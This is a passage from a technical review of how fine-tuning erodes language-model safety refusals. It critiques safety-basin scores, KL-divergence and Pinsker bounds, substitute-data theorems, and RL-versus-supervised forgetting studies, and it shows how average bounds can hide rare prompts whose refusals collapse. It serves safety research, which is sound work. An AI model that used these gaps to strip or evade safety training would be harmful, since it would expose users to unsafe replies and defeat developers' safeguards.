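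They propose measuring how well a model will withstand fine-tuning with a score called VISAGE, the average of 100 minus the attack success rate over random perturbations within that range. Their four chat models had clearly different scores, although all four refused almost every request before the perturbations. But the random-direction argument predicts a wide basin in random directions for any model with few sensitive directions, and fine-tuning follows those few directions much more closely than random perturbations do. Their finding that safety survives as long as fine-tuning stays inside the basin is true almost by definition.

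An abrupt edge may not be unique to safety. Peng and colleagues found that capability declined gradually, but *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports basins for mathematics and coding as well as safety, all inside a larger basin for basic language ability.

A constraint with slack explains the flat floor and the sudden edge, even if nothing inside the model changes suddenly. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at 4.6 and fall steadily as the weights move, and the model always gives its most likely reply, as it did in these tests. The model then keeps refusing until the log-odds fall below zero, when it starts to comply.

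| Fall in log-odds | Refusal probability | Most likely reply | True KL divergence | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | refusal | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.93 | refusal | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.64 | refusal | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.40 | answer | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The reply switches at 4.6, while the probability and the divergence change smoothly. A quadratic in the divergence gives the right general shape but is several times too small at the switch. The attack success rate over 80 requests could jump as sharply as it did only if most of the requests' margins also reached zero at about the same distance.

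*Catastrophic forgetting and safety erosion are driven by the…*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, trained a toy transformer to refuse certain inputs and then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, three times with nearly identical settings. The refusals stopped after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps. The margin between refusing and complying declined much more regularly, halving every 40 to 150 steps from a starting value of about 10. This pattern was a post hoc observation, and a toy model is weak evidence about chat models. Still, a constraint with slack would produce the same pattern, because near the boundary a tiny difference in the margin decides whether the model refuses.

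The toy result also fits poorly with a slow start. A margin that halves at regular intervals falls fastest at the beginning, whereas the bending path described by Springer and colleagues hardly affects the margin at first. They cite sudden failures in chat models as evidence for their law because a smooth fourth-power curve can look sudden. But a steadily falling margin can also look sudden, as can quadratic growth once there is a threshold.

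The time of failure would distinguish fourth-power from quadratic growth. Doubling the tolerated divergence delays failure by 19% if the divergence grows as $t^4$ and by 41% if it grows as $t^2$. Measuring this delay requires many checkpoints before the collapse, but the results of Guo and colleagues after 25 and 1,250 steps both come too late.

### Premises taken from task forgetting

These theories are about safety, but most of them take their main premises from the theory of learned tasks.

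| Theory | Optimum | Safety inputs | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | exact match to the reference distribution, or at least zero gradient | fixed distribution for each skill | small, at the start of training |
| Batra and colleagues | zero gradient, from an optimum or from using KL divergence | fixed alignment distribution | small enough for a quadratic |
| Pythia-70M study | none | the fine-tuning data being forgotten | small at each step |
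| Guo and colleagues | none, because they use KL divergence | 100 harmful prompts in the measurements | small in the formula, large in the experiments |
| Safety basin | none | 80 harmful requests | large, but in random directions |

None of them covers a harmful request that is missing from its distribution or sample. For a request that somebody has listed, the bending argument can do without an optimum and an average. After a short training time $t$, the log-odds of refusing that request change by about

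$$-t\,\nabla h\cdot g+\tfrac12t^2A,$$

and the constraint holds if any fall is smaller than the margin. The first term is the kernel prediction for a small amount of training, and the second corrects it for the bending path and the curvature of the output. Both have signs, so firmer refusals don't count as damage. The formula still fails for large changes, and a developer would have to compute it separately for each request.

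## Bounds on the average change in a model's outputs

Curvature formulas use the change in a model's weights to estimate the change in its outputs. Other analyses directly compare the output distributions before and after fine-tuning. They don't assume that the model started at an optimum for the old task, and many hold for changes of any size. But they nearly always bound or predict an average over prompts, and those prompts are often the wrong ones for assessing safety constraints.

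### A guarantee for one prompt

Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a limit on probabilities. If $p$ and $q$ are a model's distributions over replies to one prompt before and after fine-tuning, then for any set $U$ of replies

$$|p(U)-q(U)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 therefore means that no reply's probability can change by more than 0.1. If $U$ is the set of all unacceptable replies to the prompt, the inequality also limits the change in the margin $\varepsilon-p(U)$, without requiring a target reply.

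The inequality is loose when a model almost always refuses. If the probability of refusal starts at 0.99, the inequality allows it to fall to 0.89. The exact formula for two outcomes gives a minimum of 0.956, which would still satisfy a lower limit of 0.95. That formula applies because grouping replies into refusals and everything else never raises the divergence.

Long replies need a much smaller divergence per token for the same guarantee. Luo and colleagues prove that the average score on the old task changes by at most $\sqrt{H\bar D/2}$ if replies have at most $H$ tokens and their scores differ by at most 1. Here $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on the old prompts, measured along replies that the old model generates. For replies of 100 tokens, the bound guarantees a change of at most 0.1 only if $\bar D$ is at most 0.0002.

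### How much an average can hide

If the divergence averages 0.02 over many prompts, the average change in the probability of an unacceptable reply is still at most 0.1. The change on individual prompts can be far larger. Lowering a refusal probability from 0.99 to 0.01 takes a divergence of 4.5, so an average of 0.02 allows this on one prompt in 225. A type of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 can have a divergence of 200, enough to lower its refusal probability to about $10^{-88}$. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would include no prompts of that type about 90% of the time.

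*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves the corresponding result for losses. Even if the average loss rises by at most $\mu$, the loss on a share $\alpha$ of the examples can rise by more than $\tau$, as long as $\alpha\tau<\mu$. With $\mu=0.02$ and $\tau=1$, for example, almost 2% of the safe replies could become less than 37% as likely as before.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, train a model so that its reward stays high under any later change that keeps the average divergence within a limit. They limit the average because a customer's fine-tuning has to change the replies to the customer's own prompts substantially. When they fine-tuned safety-trained models on mathematics, the safety reward fell as the divergence grew, though less in larger models. Their method protects the average reward,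 so fine-tuning could still make a model respond unsafely to a rare kind of harmful request.

### Fine-tuning with substitute safety data

A bound on the average would still be useful if a theorem showed that fine-tuning keeps the average small. Chen, Shen and colleagues attempt this for customers who lack the developer's safety data and mix in a substitute. Let $S$ be the original safety data, $\hat S$ the substitute and $B$ the customer's task data. Each consists of a distribution of prompts and, for each prompt, a distribution of replies. Fine-tuning minimises

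$$L_B(w)+\lambda L_{\hat S}(w).$$

The safety gap $G_S$ is the loss on $S$ minus the lowest loss that any reply distribution could achieve. It equals the average KL divergence from the ideal reply distribution to the model's. The capability gap $G_B$ is the same quantity for the task data.

Theorem 1 bounds the safety gap. If no log-probability is larger than $C$ in absolute value, the proof gives

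$$G_S\le\frac{2C}{\lambda}+2C\,(d_{\text{prompts}}+d_{\text{replies}})+\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,\hat S).$$

The two $d$ terms sum the absolute differences between the original and substitute probabilities of prompts and of replies. The last term is the average divergence from the original replies to the substitute ones. The model therefore preserves safety better when the substitute resembles the original data and has a large weight $\lambda$.

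Theorem 2 bounds the capability gap:

$$G_B\le\lambda\sum_{x\,\in\,\hat S\,\cap\,B}\hat S(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat S(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,B(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both the substitute data and the task data. It is zero unless the two datasets contain different replies to the same prompt.

The other two theorems concern customers who use no safety data but keep the weights within a distance $r$ of the aligned weights $w_0$:

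$$G_S(w)\le G_S(w_0)+L\,r,\qquad G_B(w)\le G_B(w_0)-\frac{\|g\|^2}{2L'}.$$

In Theorem 3, $L$ is the fastest rate at which the average safety loss can change within that distance, and the bound follows almost directly from this definition. In Theorem 4, $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at $w_0$, and $L'$ limits the curvature of the task loss.

The proof of Theorem 4 takes a step of length $\|g\|/L'$, which requires $r \ge \|g\|/L'$, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. With $\|g\|=L'=1$ and $r=0.1$, the formula guarantees that the task loss falls by 0.5, but a loss with a constant slope of 1 can fall by only 0.1 within a distance of $r$.

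### Two premises that remove the difficulty

The theorems avoid an old-task optimum, but Theorems 1 and 2 depend on assumptions that exclude much of what forgetting involves.

As printed, the first assumption sets only an upper limit on log-probabilities, which every model satisfies because a log-probability is never above zero. The proof of Theorem 1 also needs a lower limit of $-C$, meaning that every reply must have a probability of at least $e^{-C}$. The proof therefore assumes that safe replies never become vanishingly unlikely, even though the theorem is meant to limit that kind of damage.

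A value of $C$ that covers every possible reply is also very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ replies of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-500}$ or less, and $C$ is at least 1,151. To reduce the term $2C/\lambda$ to 0.051, the loss at a refusal probability of 0.95, $\lambda$ would have to be about 45,000. The experiments on the trade-off used values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The proof could use a smaller $C$ that covers only the replies in the data, but those include the safe replies.

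The proof of Theorem 2 compares the fine-tuned model with a hypothetical one that gives the task data's replies on every task prompt and the substitute data's replies on all other prompts. This comparison works only if a single setting of the weights can produce all of those replies, but the paper assumes only that suitable weights exist for each prompt separately. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, and forgetting happens because a change made for one prompt alters the replies to others.

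A model with one weight shows that the difference matters. Let the log-odds of refusal be $w$ on both a harmful and a harmless prompt, with $w$ between $-4.6$ and $4.6$. The target refusal probability is 0.99 for the harmful prompt, which is in the substitute data, and 0.01 for the harmless one, which is in the task data. The model can meet either target alone, and the datasets share no prompt, so Theorem 2 gives a capability gap of zero. But with $\lambda=1$ the combined loss is lowest at $w=0$, where the model refuses each prompt half the time and the capability gap is 0.64.

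Benign fine-tuning data and harmful requests rarely share a prompt. When they share none, the comparison with the imaginary model implies that fine-tuning does not worsen performance on either the task or the substitute data, for any positive $\lambda$. A network with many surplus weights might come close to this result, but the theorem then relies on joint realisability and on training that finds the lowest combined loss.

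Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama-2-7B. They trained the base model on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on other datasets. When the substitute data used Alpaca's prompts, the loss on Orca rose less if GPT-4 had written the answers than if an older model had. It rose even less when Orca itself was the substitute. Keeping the weights close to the aligned ones also limited the rise in Orca loss, but it hindered learning of the new task more than substitute data did.

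The capability gap was smallest for code, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its small overlap with Orca. But Theorem 2 counts only identical prompts as overlap, and two collections of general instructions can be similar without sharing any prompts. More importantly, the experiments did not measure refusals or harmful answers, so they provide hardly any evidence about safety, only about forgetting one instruction dataset while learning another.

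### Predicting forgetting from the new task

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes using the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over the new task's prompts, to predict forgetting. This requires no old data.

"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, using mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use as the new tasks. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. For the same accuracy on the new task, it left the scores on six other benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The difference was similar in a model that controls a robot arm.

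To find out what determined the forgetting, they trained a small network to label images of digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it on digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so "4" was accepted for an image of a 2. The new task therefore had many equally good solutions. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic fit to each measure.

| Measure of change during fine-tuning | $R^2$ |
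|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model to the new one | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation, the largest change in any event's probability | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information on the old task | 0.58 |
| Hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs. The outputs the network learned therefore seem to matter more than the training method. The fit was weaker in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

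Shenfeld and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. If that model answers correctly with probability $a$, the closest model that is always correct keeps the same correct answers and multiplies their probabilities by $1/a$. Its divergence from the original is $-\log a$. Policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-correct model available under idealised conditions, though they concede that neural networks generally don't meet these conditions. This does not explain why a small change on new prompts should protect old behaviour, and they say they have no mechanism for that.

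The kernel formula suggests a partial explanation. In this formula, the change at an old input $x$ equals the change at a new example $b$ times $K(x,b)/K(b,b)$. For a fixed pair of inputs, this ratio doesn't depend on the training method, so forgetting would follow one curve. Another pair would have its own ratio and curve. Divergence on the new task could then predict forgetting well within a pair of tasks but poorly across pairs.

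### A weaker correlation on other tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this explanation in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training data. Across 18 runs with two small models, the correlation between divergence and this drop was 0.52, so a straight line explains only 27% of the variation in the drop ($R^2 = 0.27$).

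| Model | New task and training | KL divergence | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | knowledge, the model's own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama, 1B | knowledge, the model's own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama, 1B | knowledge, a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama, 1B | arithmetic, reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama, 1B | arithmetic, a larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |

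One run had a divergence of 3 and a drop of 14 points, while another had a divergence of 71 and no drop. Chen, Razin and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise.

They agree that reinforcement learning forgets less, and they attribute this to training on answers the current model has just written. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most runs. Supervised fine-tuning also forgot far less when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass over the data.

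A simulation illustrates their explanation. The model is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moves the new-task curve to its target and leaves the old-knowledge curve almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduces the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. With only one curve, reinforcement learning causes more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also causes forgetting when the new target is far away. Luo and colleagues likewise found substantial forgetting when they used reinforcement learning on recent visual-reasoning tasks that were unfamiliar to the model.

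Neither paper shows that the predictor works for refusals. The six language benchmarks in *RL's Razor* cover common sense, truthfulness, knowledge, instruction following and code, but not harmful requests. *Retaining by Doing* includes two safety test sets among the five tasks outside the training data, but it reports only the average over all five. A fall of 10 points on both safety sets would leave that average almost unchanged if the other three scores rose by 6.7 points each.

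### Rewards that a program can check

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to safety in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems.

In their theory, each reply to a prompt follows one of a finite number of paths. Path $r$ succeeds with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$. Training maximises the success rate minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The best solution multiplies the probability of each path by $v(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The safety rate then changes by

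$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(s,v)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[v]}.$$

Cho and colleagues present the right-hand side as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof gives an equality. The equality is more useful for a constraint because it also gives the sign of the change. Safety falls when the paths that earn rewards are less safe than the others.

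If success and safety are statistically independent across the paths, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same. Assuming independence almost assumes the conclusion, because the formula is exact. The safety rate stays the same if and only if the covariance is zero, and independence is a slightly stronger condition than zero covariance.

The strength of the KL penalty matters a lot when independence fails. For example, the original model might refuse a prompt 95% of the time and earn nothing for refusing, while the other 5% of its replies are unsafe and always earn the reward. With $\beta=1$, the safety rate falls to 87.5%. With $\beta=0.001$, the value the paper uses to train a 32-billion-parameter model, it falls to almost zero.

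Without independence, Cho and colleagues bound the change by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of the distance between the new and old distributions. In the example with $\beta=1$, this bound is 0.34 and the actual change is 0.075. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.15 and is always tighter than the $\chi^2$ bound. With $\beta=0.001$, the $\chi^2$ bound is above 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

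The theory also solves for the best behaviour on each prompt separately. A harmful request earns no reward in mathematics training, so all its paths have the same $v$ and the formula predicts no change. But the training objective averages only over mathematics prompts, so any behaviour on other prompts is equally good under it. The model's behaviour on those prompts depends on the shared weights, which both this theory and the proof of Theorem 2 leave out.

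The experiments tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training. Pooled over all models, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 after supervised fine-tuning. The results on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, are less reassuring for models that already followed instructions.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | After |
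|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
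| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

REINFORCE++ and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms. The large improvements came from a mathematics model that initially answered most of the harmful prompts. The rate rose in all three runs that started from an instruction-tuned model, and the 32B model's rise of 5.8 points is too large to be sampling noise. That model's rates changed little on the other four sets, which total 418 prompts.

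Reinforcement learning still did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning. But the supervised models learned from different data, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

### Coverage of the inputs

A divergence measured on one set of prompts limits the divergence on another only if the first set covers the second. As with failure rates, the average can grow at most $K$-fold if no prompt is more than $K$ times as likely in the second set. With $K=10$, an average divergence of 0.02 on the first set means at most 0.2 on the second, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the average change in probability to 0.32. A set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so no finite $K$ exists for a second set made up of harmful requests, and a small divergence on the mathematics problems does not limit how much refusals change.

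It is better to measure the divergence directly on harmful prompts. *DataShield* (2026) reports that it stays very small on such prompts after fine-tuning on benign examples that do little damage to safety. But the average divergence would have to be below about 0.0000025 to ensure that the refusal probability doesn't drop from 0.99 to below 0.95 on a type of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 prompts.

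Other summaries handle rare failures better. *CFA* (2026) reports the average change over the $k$ benchmarks that got worst, for every $k$, so one collapsed ability remains visible. Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a threshold. In their main experiments, the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. The limit doesn't penalize a model for making safe replies more likely, which is appropriate for a safety constraint. But it lets 250 of their 5,000 examples exceed the threshold, and it doesn't cover examples outside that set. Training also enforces the limit using estimates from small batches, so the model may still violate it.

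Coverage alone can't provide a guarantee for every prompt. There are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so any distribution gives some of them such low probability that a bound on the average change hardly limits the change on those prompts.

### Smoothness between inputs

A guarantee for unlisted prompts needs some relation between the changes on different prompts. Suppose that the change in refusal log-odds differs by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two prompts, and that every harmful prompt lies within a distance $r$ of a tested one. If no tested prompt's log-odds fell by more than $a$, none of the others fell by more than

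$$a+L\,r.$$

With $a=0.5$, $L=2$ and $r=0.3$, the log-odds of refusal can fall by at most 1.1. A model that refused all these prompts with probability 0.99 would stay above the limit of 0.95, since reaching that limit would take a fall of 1.65.

Only the change has to be smooth, so the original model may refuse one request and answer a very similar one, as long as fine-tuning shifts the log-odds of both by similar amounts. In the lazy regime, the shifts at $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\,\|\Delta\|$. The distance between the output gradients therefore serves as the distance between prompts, and the length of the weight change serves as $L$. Comparing output distributions alone gives no such bound, because it treats the replies to different prompts as unrelated.

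Testing could still require an impractical number of prompts. If prompts varied along only ten dimensions and each needed ten test values, covering every combination would take ten billion prompts.
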